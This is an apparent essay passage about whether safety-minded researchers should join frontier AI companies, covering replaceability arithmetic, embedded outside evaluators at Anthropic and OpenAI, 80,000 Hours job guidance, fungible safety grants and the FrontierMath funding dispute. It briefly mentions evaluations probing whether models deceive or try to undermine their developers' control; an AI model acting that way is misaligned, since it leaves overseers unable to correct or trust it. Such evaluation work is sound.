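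Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about six weeks before Bengio's appeal. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he announced that he was joining METR. He thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win. He expects that researchers could build the technical tools for this, but he thinks the political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that agree to hold back together.

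Benton doubts that the political will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. So he wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent checks.

Benton accepts the premise about access but draws the opposite conclusion: because insiders know so much more than everyone else, one of the best things they can do is help outsiders find out what insiders know. He can probably do that better because he worked at Anthropic, so his years there may have been worthwhile even if staying would not have been.

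Safety researchers who stayed have written less about their reasons, and a direct public reply to Bengio from any of them is hard to find. Benton says many of those he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take over if their companies stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Bengio quotes Coxon describing an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. Benton and Coxon both quit, but their descriptions fit the behaviour of the Anthropic staff who, as Nolan reported, publicly endorsed Coxon's warning and kept their jobs.

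### Would somebody else do the job?

Most of these arguments assume that it matters who does the job. If a company can easily hire someone just as good, it makes little difference whether a particular researcher accepts or refuses.

Suppose a company offers a safety job to its best candidate, who would produce 10 units of risk reduction a year in that role (all figures here are invented). The runner-up would produce 7. The candidate could instead produce 6 at a nonprofit, and the runner-up could produce 4 elsewhere.

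| The candidate's choice | Company job | The other person's or job's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the company | 10 | Runner-up elsewhere: 4 | 14 |
| Joins the nonprofit | 7, from the runner-up | Candidate at the nonprofit: 6 | 13 |

Counting only the candidate's own work, the company job is better by 4 units, 10 against 6. Its lead shrinks to 1 unit when the runner-up's work is included. The candidate would do only 3 units more at the company than the runner-up, which alone would favor the nonprofit, but the runner-up would then be free to do 4 units of good elsewhere. The nonprofit could also find someone else, who would give up another job, so a complete calculation never quite ends. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight.

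People more often use replaceability to excuse taking a harmful job, by arguing that someone else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours answers that a company generally offers a job to the person it expects to do it best. Hiring is imperfect, but an offer is some evidence that the candidate would do better work than the runner-up, and doing harmful work better means doing more harm. If the candidate would do 10 units of harm and the runner-up 7, accepting the job adds 3 units of harm. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talented people, so the job might otherwise stay empty. If there is an even chance of that, the expected harm without the candidate is 3.5 units, and accepting adds 6.5. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a strong moral case against doing something harmful yourself, even if it would happen anyway.

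The same reasoning makes good jobs more valuable. If a company can't easily replace an excellent safety researcher, losing one does more damage than we would expect if we assumed someone equally good would fill the job.

The reader who replied to the forum post thought that runners-up would on average be less skilled and less concerned about safety. People in an organisation tend to adopt each other's beliefs, so every employee who worries about safety makes the whole company slightly more careful. If this influence is worth 2 units a year, the candidate's advantage over an indifferent runner-up in the good job rises from 3 units to 5. In the harmful job, the damage from accepting falls from 3 units to 1, so accepting still does more harm than good.

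The reader went further and thought capability jobs were probably worth taking for the same reason. Colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist who talks about extinction, since that is the specialist's job, but may listen to a worried engineer. In the example, the job would be worth taking only if the engineer's influence were worth more than 3 units a year and survived the pressures on belief that Zarkesh describes.

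A safety job is also less likely than other jobs to go to a less concerned replacement. The runner-up for a post on Anthropic's safety team has probably completed the same courses and fellowships as the person hired, and Zarkesh says that Anthropic selects altruistic people in general. The argument about motives therefore applies more to ordinary engineering jobs, where the replacement may well be indifferent but the work is also more likely to do harm.

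All of this treats the decision as one person's. The forum post's author objected to that, comparing refusing a job to joining a protest, which achieves little if only one person turns up. If one candidate refuses, the company hires the second best. If the best twenty refuse, it hires the twenty-first, who might produce 3 units instead of 10. The author would welcome this, preferring to see "less talented sketchy-looking people" in those jobs, because talented idealists make the companies look better than they are. People who think the safety work is useful will expect such a boycott to make dangerous models more dangerous, while those who think it is only publicity will expect no harm. Replaceability can't settle that disagreement, because both sides have to estimate how useful the work is before they can calculate the effect of refusing it.

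Companies make the same argument when they say that a less careful competitor would take their place if they slowed down. The post's author noticed that the staff of every leading company can say this about the others, and they can't all be right. Zarkesh worries that people who need the argument will look for reasons to believe it.

### Outside evaluators with a desk inside

In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*,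 but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

That exception became important on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, so readers know roughly what they are missing, though they have to trust METR's account of it.

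OpenAI's terms are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

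Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the limits of the review. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still get the full report. Transluce accepts no payment for the work and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

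Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These agreements weaken the premise about access most for people who want to find out how dangerous a model is and tell others. METR's staff at Anthropic now see much of what an employee would. They are also freer to publish, since METR can release a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes, while Carlsmith needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there. If access raises the value of the nonprofit job in the example above from 6 units to 8, joining the nonprofit gives a total of 15, compared with 14 for joining the company, and the candidate should turn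 the company down.

The premise holds up better for people who want to change how companies train their models. Most of the evaluators are there to check safety claims, and they don't decide what the next training run will reward. A researcher who wants to try a new method on the largest models still needs a company's permission and its chips. Most applicants also can't choose to be an evaluator instead of an employee, because there are so few positions. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have twelve people in total.

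Critics doubt that even those few can accomplish much. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the access began, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that hosts some of them. Gyges even says that offering METR as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. If so, evaluators face the same charge as safety staff, that their presence makes a company look more trustworthy than it is. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if companies withhold access or ignore the findings.

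In its November assessment, METR told the public how much of the evidence Anthropic had removed, which answers part of this criticism. The assessment doesn't show that Anthropic would change its plans because of an evaluator's findings.

Evaluators also depend on the people who stayed at the companies. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee who knows which training records to look at can save a visiting team weeks of searching, and Transluce has only six weeks. So the agreements give some researchers a good reason to work outside the companies, but they also make candid employees inside them more useful than before.

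## What career advisers recommend and how job boards list roles

Most people looking for a job in AI safety read a career guide and look through a list of vacancies. Few will calculate how much METR's desk at Anthropic adds to the value of working for a nonprofit. Many get both the guide and the list from 80,000 Hours, whose staff decide which jobs at frontier companies to list and what warnings to attach.

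### How the guidance changed

80,000 Hours published its first guide to these jobs in June 2023 with the verdict "it's complicated", which it has kept since. It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but wasn't confident enough to recommend one over another. It thought advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful in general, but expected many capability jobs, especially junior ones, to do no harm and perhaps some good. It reasoned that a beginner has little effect either way, while the skills, contacts and credentials from a leading company ("career capital") stay useful for a whole career. It guessed that recommending potentially harmful jobs was sometimes right, but said it could easily change its mind.

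In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite its guide to working for AI companies because the previous year's events had made it more concerned about such jobs. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, and he had regained control after employees threatened to leave. The company's Superalignment team then collapsed, and its non-disparagement agreements caused an outcry. The new version, published that August, also explained why 80,000 Hours still thought some people should take these jobs.

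In 2023 the list of jobs to avoid covered some technical work, such as making the training of very large models more efficient, and probably marketing, commercialisation and fundraising. In 2024 it grew to cover all research and engineering aimed at more powerful models, as well as product, design, communications, human resources, sales and operations. In the summary of advantages, high pay and prestige replaced the chance to shape a company's approach to safety, which had been one of three advantages listed in 2023.

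In early September 2026, the 80,000 Hours guide was still mostly the August 2024 text. 80,000 Hours had updated a few names and links, but the guide still listed the leading companies "as of summer 2024", including Meta. It doesn't seem to have been revised after Coxon's resignation or Bengio's appeal. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a late November post for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) urged people who can't change careers to put pressure on politicians. He thinks the public as a whole could probably affect the outcome more than the AI companies can.

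### The rule and its weak point

80,000 Hours favours jobs that deal directly with catastrophic risk: technical safety research, some governance work, policies for releasing models safely, and information security. It recommends avoiding the other jobs unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about them. It also advises people in either kind of job to be willing to leave if they conclude that their work is harmful.

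The verdict is "it's complicated" partly because 80,000 Hours is unsure how bad it is to speed up AI. It thinks the simple argument that faster progress leaves less time to prepare is powerful. But if researchers hold back while the world's supply of chips keeps growing, progress could later come in a more dangerous burst. A careful company that stays ahead might also keep careless ones out. So 80,000 Hours considers refusing work that mainly speeds up AI a reasonable rule of thumb, but not decisive in every case.

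It also ranks capability jobs by how much they speed up AI progress. Training larger models on more data probably speeds it up the most, while adapting a finished model or building applications speeds it up less. By that reasoning, an engineer who stops an airline's chatbot from inventing refund rules does less damage than one who trains the next model.

The rule depends on applicants knowing what a job is for, which they learn mostly from its label. Someone who follows the rule will turn down an honestly advertised product job but may accept the same job under a safety title. If enough good engineers follow it, companies also gain more from putting "safety" in the title.

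### What the experts said

For the first guide, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. It picked people it considered well informed and knew to have a range of views. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* gives their answers in full.

The answers are hard to sort, but by a rough count, five of the eleven were open to such jobs under certain conditions, two thought it depended on the work, one was sceptical by default, and three were opposed or close to it.

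Part of the disagreement was about how much one person matters. A supporter argued that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the field. An opponent replied, in effect, that this average is misleading because a few top researchers and engineers account for a large share of progress. Both could be right about different applicants. The opponent's point applies most to exceptional people, who also have the most to offer a safety project.

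They also disagreed about whether time is running out. One opponent imagined a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without an artificial general intelligence to study, or 10 years with one. If humanity had only five years between building the system and somebody destroying the world with it, researchers could solve half the problem in that time. The other half would take ten years of work beforehand, so they wouldn't finish if the system arrived in eight years. The supporter who cited the conference figures doubted that speeding AI up somewhat would reduce safety much, as long as it left safety-minded people better placed later.

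Even some respondents who were open to these jobs worried about how the jobs affect people. One had noticed that staff at companies working on capabilities tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy. Another favoured taking such a job to build skills, but only for people who keep reading about AI risk and keep friends who worry about it.

80,000 Hours thinks the eleven answers probably represent the range of views among the wider group. The answers can't show how common each view is, because 80,000 Hours chose people partly for their differences. Anonymity let the respondents speak freely, but readers can't tell whether any of them worked for a frontier company. A second survey informed the 2023 guide and a third informed its revision, but the guide doesn't give the number of respondents or how their answers split.

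The question was about jobs that advance capabilities, and only a few respondents mentioned misleading labels. One advised looking at the team as well as the organisation, since some companies that talk a lot about safety have large teams speeding up capabilities. Another warned readers not to fall for "paper-thin excuses" about how a project might one day help alignment.

### Should the job board list OpenAI?

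In July 2024, while 80,000 Hours was rewriting its guide, Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, called for its job board to drop OpenAI. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024), he cited OpenAI's broken promise of computing power, its non-disparagement agreements, and a former board member's account of Altman misleading the board. He accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but he thought this took unusual skill and inside knowledge, and that a public list of vacancies would not select for either.

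Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied the same evening. Barnes had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, but said listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. The job board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. Barnes argued that keeping OpenAI's models from leaking is good for the world even if the company is reckless, and that safety researchers there could still do important work even if they had little power.

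This was a big change from a few months earlier. Another participant quoted an 80,000 Hours staff member who wrote in February 2024 that a job at one of these companies, "even in non-safety roles", could be the best step for some readers, and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs.

Raemon then asked how the job board would notice if OpenAI advertised a fake safety job. His example was a real vacancy for an alignment researcher, whose duties included writing code for training models, running experiments, and building tools for managing human data. Applicants were also expected to want powerful AI to stay under human control. He put the chance that it was really a capability job "that pays token lip service to alignment" at 60%. Barnes thought the duties looked fine given the team's stated purpose of finding ways to make AI follow human intent even when people can no longer supervise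 it directly.

Raemon also asked how likely a job would have to be a fake before the board stopped listing it. Barnes didn't feel confident giving a probability, but the arithmetic is simple if we invent some values. Suppose a genuine safety job is worth 10 units of risk reduction a year, a fake one is worth nothing, and the applicant's next-best job is worth 6. If the chance of a fake is *p*, the listed job is worth

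*10 × (1 − p)*

which falls below 6 once *p* passes 40%. If the fake job does 3 units of harm, the limit drops to about 31%. On these figures Raemon's 60% would rule the job out, and a 10% chance of a fake would not. But an applicant whose alternative is worth 9 should refuse the harmless kind of fake at anything above 10%. A job board shows everyone the same list, although the people with the best alternatives ought to be the most suspicious of it.

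Barnes said it would count against a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, published research that didn't match its description, or changed its stated goal to have less to do with safety. Barnes saw an extra risk of safety work blending into product work on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, and said the job board already left out some OpenAI jobs because it doubted they were really about safety.

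These checks are sensible but slow. The Superalignment team lasted less than a year, so a one-year publication test would never have flagged it. A new employee could also spend that year on product work while the rest of the team published. People also have to agree on what counts as relevant research, and Miller and his critics later disagreed about whether the elicitation paper from Anthropic's fellowship qualified.

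Raemon thought the board trusted team descriptions too much, given OpenAI's record. He pointed out that a company can mislead applicants without lying, because its researchers may be wrong about how much their work on current models will help with more dangerous ones. Barnes did not expect the descriptions to be outright lies, but accepted that the teams might get too few resources to meet their goals.

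### What a listing adds

One participant asked who would end up doing good work at OpenAI only because this board listed the job. Anyone suited to OpenAI's safety teams has surely heard of the company already, so the listing probably has the most effect on someone who is undecided and takes it as a sign of the board's approval. Jeff Kaufman, who defended the board's general approach, conceded that he couldn't identify anyone whose plans the OpenAI safety listings would improve, though he didn't think they did much harm either. Security jobs are different, since a good security engineer might never have thought of applying to an AI company.

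Owen Cotton-Barratt expected many readers to take a listing as an endorsement despite any small print. He suggested splitting the job board into one section for organisations that 80,000 Hours would endorse and another for jobs that might be valuable at employers it has doubts about. He said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users saw the listings as endorsements. Such a survey would be cheap to run, and we would learn more about diversion from it than from another argument over the wording.

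Habryka liked the idea of separate sections but wanted the board to be much blunter about the companies it listed. His draft warning compared working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does. Cotton-Barratt preferred a more polite version, partly because if an adviser calls a company hostile, the company may treat the adviser as an enemy, which would make things harder for the people who followed the advice.

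The board changed its wording in smaller steps. At first the note on OpenAI's listings mentioned only that the company was in the news over its safety work. On 5 July the board added that it did not necessarily recommend other jobs there. By 8 August it had changed "recommended" to "posted" when describing particular OpenAI jobs. It had also replaced the "considerations" about working at a frontier company with "concerns about doing harm" and mentioned OpenAI's treatment of staff. Raemon called this an improvement. Between the July and August changes, another reader had reported being unable to find the disclaimer.

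A critic raised the complaint again in 2025, after 80,000 Hours launched a video channel with a popular film about an AI catastrophe. The critic followed the links from the film and found that three of the top five vacancies were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the guide on whether to work there was much harder to find. The critic suggested flagging risky jobs, listing them separately, or sending applicants through the guide first. Another idea was a short questionnaire, like the ones investors fill in before buying risky investments.

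The board answered that its policy was not to post capability jobs at frontier companies and that it welcomed reports of jobs that were safety in name only. It also said it would not list a job it thought harmful in the hope that a careful applicant would do less damage than someone else. By then the board was stricter than the guide, which still allows a capability job for someone who trusts the company enough. The policy should keep out capability jobs that are honestly labeled, but it will catch mislabeled ones only if staff or readers notice the problem.

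Newcomers may never see the guide. In May 2026 Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, about moving into AI risk work within months. The published summary directs people to a BlueDot Impact course and then to the job board, without mentioning the rule about frontier companies. Todd also said that many organisations 80,000 Hours considers valuable are short of operations and communications staff. The 80,000 Hours guide tells people to avoid those jobs at frontier companies, but someone who remembers only that AI safety needs operations staff could easily apply for one there.

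### Advisers with simpler answers

Mowshowitz said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the organization's guidance on capability jobs was very wrong. He didn't object to people joining a frontier company to do safety work if they had evaluated the work and found that it wouldn't effectively become capability work. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shares his view of the danger to build more powerful models for career capital. He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps low thousands, directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways, which would make each of them matter far more than one author in 6,000.

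A 2025 essay advises engineers against taking any job at a frontier company, even to sound the alarm later, because companies will probably keep the crucial information for senior staff and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. It recommends working in policy and technical governance instead, or at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research.

| Adviser | Safety job at a frontier company | Capability job there |
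|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Consider it | Avoid it unless you trust the company a great deal |
| Mowshowitz | Reasonable if you have checked the work | Don't take it |
| The 2025 essay | Don't take it | Don't take it |
| Bengio, to safety-minded staff | Leave | Leave |

Refusing all jobs at frontier AI companies is the only advice here that works even when job titles are false, because it doesn't depend on the title. But people who follow it also turn down any safety jobs there that really do reduce risk. That loss is large if most of those jobs are useful and few are mislabeled, but close to zero if, according to the essay, most of them mainly help the company sell its models.

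A reader of the 2024 revision suggested, as a compromise, keeping the verdict but telling people to "err on the side of not joining". The reader feared that people who think of themselves as smart and moral would assume the warnings were about somebody else. The guide encourages this to some extent, because it says these jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, and probably far more than half of its readers believe that about themselves.

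### What the advisers have at stake

In a footnote to its guide, 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky cofounded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Amodei owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The footnote is attached to a link to Karnofsky's article about what AI companies can do to reduce risk. Readers who skip the notes would miss the disclosure, which is just as relevant to the guide's advice about which companies to trust.

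Another connection is Carlsmith, who moved from the same funder to Anthropic and whose account of that decision the guide recommends as further reading. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues more broadly that effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours grew out of, is now too close to the AI companies. Social ties could influence the advice even if no money changes hands, since advisers may find it hard to tell the public that their friends' jobs are harmful.

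None of this shows that Anthropic or the funder influenced the advice. The guide is harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic, which could reflect bias, but OpenAI had also given it more to criticise by 2024. The rule against capability jobs applies to Anthropic too. In its favour, 80,000 Hours has published answers from experts who think such jobs are indefensible, and it links to a critical comparison of the companies. A fair test would be how quickly it revises its advice when the bad news is about Anthropic, such as the weakened commitments described in Zarkesh's letter.

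Critics of the companies also have interests. Bengio is hiring for LawZero, and the nonprofits the 2025 essay recommends compete with frontier companies for engineers. Advisers of every kind would find it awkward to admit they had sent people to the wrong jobs for years.

### What applicants can check

80,000 Hours recommends using AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, to compare their public behaviour. The scores can help someone choose between Anthropic and Meta, but no one could learn from them that one team at Anthropic spends its time on customer complaints. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours guide gave better advice for that problem, which was to check the specific project rather than what the company calls it.

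An applicant could ask what the team's last two projects were and who chose them, what the team would stop doing if the company needed help with a launch, and whether the team has ever delayed a launch. They could also use Barnes's criteria to ask what the team has published and whether its stated goal has changed. People who recently left the team are worth talking to because they no longer need the manager's approval. Confidentiality will prevent some answers, and a refusal to describe unreleased models is normal, but it is more worrying if nobody can explain the team's purpose.

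In the same discussion, Neel Nanda warned against rejecting projects just because they advance capabilities. He struggled to think of useful safety work that didn't, and suggested asking how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety. This test is fairer to good research, but it is much harder for an outsider to apply, and a recruiter can nearly always claim the balance is favourable.

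The other checks are for people who have already joined. 80,000 Hours tells them to keep friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, to spend some working time with an outside research group if they can, and to stay financially and psychologically ready to quit. In the 2023 version of this advice, it suggested having enough savings to last at least 6 to 12 months.

Being ready to quit helps even after an applicant has believed a false label. If the job is worth 2 units a year and the alternative was worth 10, the applicant loses 8 units a year by staying. That adds up to 24 units over three years, but only 6 for someone who notices after six months and leaves three months later. For a person who is easily fooled but quick to leave, having savings to live on after quitting may do more good than asking better interview questions.

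Another suggestion from the comments is to donate the difference between the company's salary and what a safety job elsewhere would pay. Employees who do this can be more confident that they aren't staying for the money, but donating makes it harder to build savings, at least in the first year.

Speaking up inside the company may be harder than the guide implies. One commenter reported a bullying manager at a media company at 23 and won, but called it the hardest thing they had ever done and quit right after. Another represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute, and HR then called intimidating meetings over trivial remarks. Neither worked at an AI company, and two stories are weak evidence, but both had a much simpler complaint than that their employer's research agenda is really product work.

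80,000 Hours has published no evidence that these checks keep people out of mislabeled jobs or get them out sooner. Benton and Coxon show that some people do leave. *What should you do next?*, a 2026 80,000 Hours page with advice for frontier company staff and others, gives two more examples. Jade Leung left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left to found a forecasting nonprofit. But these are well-known cases, and nobody has counted the people who planned to leave if the work went wrong and then stayed. There is also no evidence that those who left did so because they had followed this advice.

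80,000 Hours could learn more than anyone else about what AI safety jobs involve, because it advises people one to one before they accept them. It could ask people to write down what they expect to work on, how likely they think it is to reduce risk, and what would make them quit. A year later it could ask what they had worked on. People might be reluctant to admit a mistake, and confidentiality would hide some details, but even fifty honest answers would show how often a job labeled as safety turned out to be something else.

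## Grants and investments that end up paying for other work

A donor's money for safety can, in effect, pay for something else even when everyone on the funded team spends the whole year on real safety research, so a survey of employees would miss the problem.

### How a safety grant can buy model training

Money is *fungible*, meaning one dollar can replace another, so a gift for one purpose can free the recipient's own money for another. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million next year on its safety team and $90 million on training models. A donor then gives it $4 million on condition that all of it goes to the safety team.

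| | Safety team | Model training |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | $10m | $90m |
| Grant, and the team's budget stays the same | $10m | $94m |
| Grant, and the team's budget grows by $1m | $11m | $93m |
| Grant, and the team's budget grows by $4m | $14m | $90m |

The company keeps its promise in all three lower rows. Its accounts would show the donor's $4 million paying the salaries of safety researchers, even in the second row, where the gift let the company spend $4 million more on model training.

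If *f* is the fraction of the grant that really adds to the safety budget, the grant is worth

*G × (f × s + (1 − f) × m)*

where *G* is its size, *s* is the value of a dollar of safety work and *m* the value of a dollar of whatever else the company buys. Say that a million dollars of safety work is worth 3 units of risk reduction and a million dollars of model training is worth −1. The $4 million grant then does 12 units of good if all of it adds to the safety budget and 4 units of harm if none does. It breaks even when *f* is a quarter. If the donor could have got 8 units from a nonprofit, the company is the better choice only when *f* is above three quarters.

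Earmarking the money doesn't raise *f*, which depends on how much the company would have spent on safety without the gift. The donor can't observe that amount. Last year's safety budget gives some indication of it, but a company that expects donations can plan a smaller budget in advance.

Fungibility does much less damage at a nonprofit that does only risk-reducing work, because the money a gift frees up goes to more of that work. Money is also fungible between donors. If a large funder was about to cover a project's last $50,000 and a small donor pays it first, the small donor has in effect financed the large funder's next grant. That is fine if the next grant is a good one, but the small donor didn't choose it.

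### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

One of the most disputed grants in the field went to OpenAI when it was still a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017), now Coefficient Giving, recommended $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything.

Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI, and said so in its explanation of the grant. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other member. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

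Open Philanthropy justified such a large grant by arguing that if AI that transforms society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on risk. That forecast about OpenAI's importance has held up very well, but this doesn't settle whether a board seat was a good way to act on it.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was mainly getting a respected funder's public endorsement. Later critics similarly argued, in hindsight, that the grant helped OpenAI present itself as safe and encouraged people to work there, though nobody has measured either effect.

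Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the funder's grants, later reviewed the correspondence, talked to Karnofsky, and concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner or received more from its first backers. He thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would never have started without it. He also hoped that the funder's involvement had slowed AI progress, and doubted that it had sped progress up.

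If the money was fungible and other funding would have replaced the $30 million grant, the grant did little to accelerate OpenAI. But it was large relative to OpenAI's budget. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, which puts the total near $32 million. The grant provided $10 million a year, almost a third of that.

One critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, each with a 1% chance of producing a spectacular model. A $30 million grant would buy 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one success. But if OpenAI could already afford 200 draws, the grant would only raise its chance from about 87% to 90%. Moskovitz disliked the analogy. He had sat on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, and had seen investors fund it based on a good story and modest milestones, without waiting for a breakthrough. He also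 noted that OpenAI's founders had promised up to $1 billion, some of which it could presumably have used.

The board seat is harder to judge because much of what happened is confidential. Karnofsky gave it up after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board and was one of the directors who briefly ousted Sam Altman in 2023. Defenders say the firing could easily have lasted, as betting markets indicated at the time, so the influence was real even though the attempt to remove him failed. Others think the mistake was to fight so little for the seats in the years between. A forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that the seat had led to good changes she wasn't free to describe, but this is hearsay about confidential events and therefore weak evidence.

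Karnofsky later said that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he also said that OpenAI had done good things and set important precedents.

This grant mostly doesn't fit the definition of misallocation, because no label misled the donor, Open Philanthropy. It wrote that it was funding a capability organisation and explained what it hoped to get in return. If the bargain was poor, Open Philanthropy misjudged it despite having accurate information about the work. One critic suggested that the same money could have run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, for about a decade at its 2017 budget. That comparison is right only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given the money to such a group, and it had plenty left to fund both.

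A misleading label may have harmed the people who saw a safety funder's name next to OpenAI's and took a job there without reading the explanation.

### Early money for Anthropic

Anthropic's first backers bought shares. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who gives heavily to work on AI risk, led its first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent donor to similar causes, invested about $500 million.

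This diverted money from safety if the investor had set it aside for safety grants, at least until the shares pay out, but not if the investor would otherwise have bought shares in a software company.

How much an investment affects Anthropic depends on who else was willing to invest. The first investors in a new company with an unusual mission matter more, for good or ill, because it gets fewer offers than a famous company, which can easily replace any one investor. Buying shares from an existing shareholder gives the company no money.

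An investor who put $1 million into an AI company, saw it grow to $100 million and gave away 80% would donate $80 million. A grant made at the start would have been $1 million, so the later gift does more good if a dollar given now does at least an eightieth as much good as a dollar given then. It probably does, even if early money was especially valuable. But this comparison leaves out the effects of the investment itself. If it sped up the development of dangerous systems, the donations have to make up for that first. The shares are also worth most if the company has been very successful at building powerful models, so the most money becomes available in the futures with the least time left to spend it.

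The money may also never arrive. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares for more than $1 billion, and the proceeds went to creditors.

Investors also relied on what Anthropic said it would do. In 2022 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that it needed models close to the state of the art to study their safety, but that it shouldn't race ahead or build bigger models than others. If Zarkesh is right that the company later gave up this restraint, an investor who believed Amodei's statement was in much the same position as the researchers who joined OpenAI for its pledge of computing power. The investment would count as misallocation only if insiders already knew that the restraint wouldn't last.

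### Epoch AI and the mathematicians

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies how fast AI is advancing. Slashdot, relaying a news report from early 2025, said Open Philanthropy was its primary funder. Better forecasts help people prepare for dangerous systems, so a funder concerned about risk has good reason to pay for them.

In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The models available at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25%, as Fortune (2025) reported. The same day, the public learned that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

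In January, after a contractor complained online, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch was still preparing to withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

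Epoch AI had asked the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed to sign confidentiality agreements and avoid emailing about the problems, so many assumed that no AI company would see the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI earlier. Epoch later acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, without naming the company, but hadn't done so consistently.

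The mathematicians are a much clearer case of possible diversion than the donors. Any mathematician who wrote problems to give the world an early warning of dangerous abilities, and who would have refused to help OpenAI measure its progress, would have given their labour because of a false impression. Work done for the advertised fee of $300 to $1,000 a problem, or for the enjoyment of hard mathematics, doesn't count as diverted. Some participants in the online argument said there were clearly mathematicians of the first kind, but nobody counted them.

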